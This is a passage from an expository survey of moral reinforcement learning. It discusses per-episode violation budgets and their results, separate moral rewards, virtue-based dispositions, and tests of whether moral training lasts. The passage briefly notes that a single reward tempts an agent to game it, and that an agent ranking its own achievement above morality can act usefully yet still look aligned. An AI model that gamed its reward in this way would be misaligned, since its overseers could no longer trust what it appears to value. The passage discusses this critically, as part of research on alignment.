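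They propose scoring each episode before taking the average. If $G$ is the pair of totals for one episode, its game score and its violations, and $u$ turns that pair into a single score, the usual approach maximises $u(\mathbb{E}[G])$ and theirs maximises $\mathbb{E}[u(G)]$. The two are the same when $u$ is a weighted sum. Their $u$ counts the game score in full if violations stay within a budget and almost not at all if they exceed it, then subtracts a point per violation. With a budget of one, an episode that earns 35 points scores about 34 with one killing and about −2 with two. Two episodes with one killing each therefore score far more on average than one clean episode and one with two killings.

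At each step the agent receives the change in this score. It also sees its running totals, because its best action depends on whether it has used up the budget. The following results come from about 2,400 episodes per method.

| Training method | Average game score | Episodes with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of one per episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
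| Adaptive multiplier on the average | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed weight on killings | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

Singh and colleagues compared agents with similar scores so that the comparison would not simply reflect how much score each gave up. A plot of average score against average violations could not separate the methods. To check whether the running totals explained the result, they also gave the same totals to an agent with a fixed weight, but its worst episodes did not improve as much. In a second dilemma, about cutting too much wood, the agent with the budget committed more than one violation in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the agent with the multiplier.

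The evidence for the per-episode method is weaker than it looks from the last column. The fixed-weight agent scored a point more and killed more creatures overall, so its tail is worse partly because its average is higher. In the killing dilemma, the budget and the multiplier differ by less than one episode in a hundred. Each method had only three training runs, and one run collapsed in the wood-cutting dilemma.

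The moral argument also has a gap. Singh and colleagues say that good conduct in one episode doesn't restore a creature killed in another. That is true, but the two agents in the example above each harm ten people, and spreading the harm over ten runs doesn't restore anyone either. A designer who simply adds up welfare has no reason to prefer either agent. Justifying a budget per run requires a further premise, such as that each run affects a separate group with its own claim to protection, or that many harms at once do damage that single harms don't.

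The agent with the budget still killed a creature in about half of its episodes, because the budget allowed one. A strict version killed almost none and scored 30.9. An agent that uses most of its allowance has learned a limit, but its aim may be the same as that of an agent that never had a limit. Reporting the worst tenth of runs is useful whether or not the aim has changed, because a habit that usually works can fail badly in rare situations.

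### Whether one number can hold several reasons

A tester also needs a standard to judge the agent by, and ordinary reinforcement learning supplies only the reward. Aleks Knoks and Marija Slavkovik argue in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that this isn't enough. They start from the philosophical view that morality is one normative domain among several, so the same act can be prudent, legal and morally wrong. In reinforcement learning, the reward defines what is good for the agent or its task, much as self-interest does for a person. Since what is best for the task can be morally bad, morality needs its own reward function, separate from the task's. They object to policy orchestration because it mixes the two.

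They add that even a separate moral reward is too simple if it is a single number. In their drowning child case, the rescuer breaks a promise to meet a friend. The promise is outweighed but still counts, which is why she should apologise to the friend afterwards. Philosophers call such considerations contributory reasons, to distinguish them from the overall verdict they lead to. A reward of 7 for saving the child could be 10 for the rescue minus 3 for the broken promise, or 7 for a rescue with no promise involved. The agent would choose the same act in both cases, but it would owe an apology only in the first.

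One reply is to keep a separate reward for each value, as some versions of ethical embedding do. Knoks and Slavkovik think this partly solves the problem, because each reward can then stand for a different reason. But they object to these versions' fixed rankings of values, and to their listing the agent's own achievement among the moral values. If achievement ranks above any of the others, the agent will sometimes do what is useful instead of what is right, and its policy will still count as aligned with the full set of values.

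A designer can accept most of this and still add up the payoffs when the agent has to act, because the agent can do only one thing at a time and something has to settle the conflict. A weighted sum loses information about who gained and who lost only if she discards the separate payoffs. If she stores the principal's payoff and the neighbours' payoff separately and combines them only at the last step, she can explain afterwards that the agent chose plan C because the neighbours gained five units, although the principal got two points less than under plan B.

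Separate rewards also help with testing, because a tester can apply a moral reward to an agent that never trained on it. Tennant and colleagues did this when they scored every model against both the norm and the sum of payoffs. But defining a standard clearly doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn it. Their third model trained on a purely moral reward whose meaning was fully explicit, and it still learned to cooperate when that made both players worse off.

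### Dispositions instead of rewards

Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, object to rules and rewards more generally. They argue that rules fail in ambiguous or changing situations and don't form lasting habits, while a single reward hides conflicts between values and gives the agent an incentive to game it. They turn instead to virtue ethics, which puts character first, and treat a virtue in a machine as a disposition of its policy that persists when incentives, partners or circumstances change.

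They therefore propose two kinds of test. One replaces the agent's partners with new ones, and the other reverses the incentives so that good behaviour is no longer rewarded. Each measures how much of the disposition remains. They report no experiments, but Tennant and colleagues in effect changed the agent's partner when they used a random opponent.

Their most concrete training method, which they take from earlier work, subtracts a penalty from the reward:

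$$J = \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda L$$

$L$ is the average squared difference between the agent's action probabilities and those of a "virtue prior", a policy that represents how a virtuous agent would tend to act. In an earlier test, set in a role-playing game about an official who might be arrested, raising λ made the agent choose the honest action more often, until it did so about as often as the prior. Mathematically, $L$ resembles the KL penalty that keeps a language model close to its reference model, so a defender of reward design can reasonably point out that this alternative to penalties includes a penalty itself.

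She can also question the tests. In the table of four agents, the fixed habit persists through every change of payoffs and partners, so a test that rewards persistence would rank it first. But a generous person keeps her money when she notices that a gift would do no good. Ghasemi and Crowley want "context-sensitive ethical competence", so they would presumably agree that a good disposition sometimes requires a different act. The tester then has to decide in advance which changes should alter the agent's choice, which requires something like a welfare weight or a κ.

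Only the critique's demand for durability is still justified. Reward designers can partly meet it by training with many partners and payoffs, keeping separate rewards for separate values, and setting limits on single episodes. Ghasemi and Crowley leave open whether every such method ends up as a single reward again, and suggest that this may be a limit of reinforcement learning itself.

It is harder to make the effects of moral training last through further training. Tennant and colleagues trained some models on their own payoffs for 500 episodes, then switched to a moral reward for another 500. The models partly gave up their selfish strategy, and in later tests they played much like those given only moral training. The experiment did not include the opposite switch, which would show how long a morally trained model keeps cooperating once its reward favours defection.
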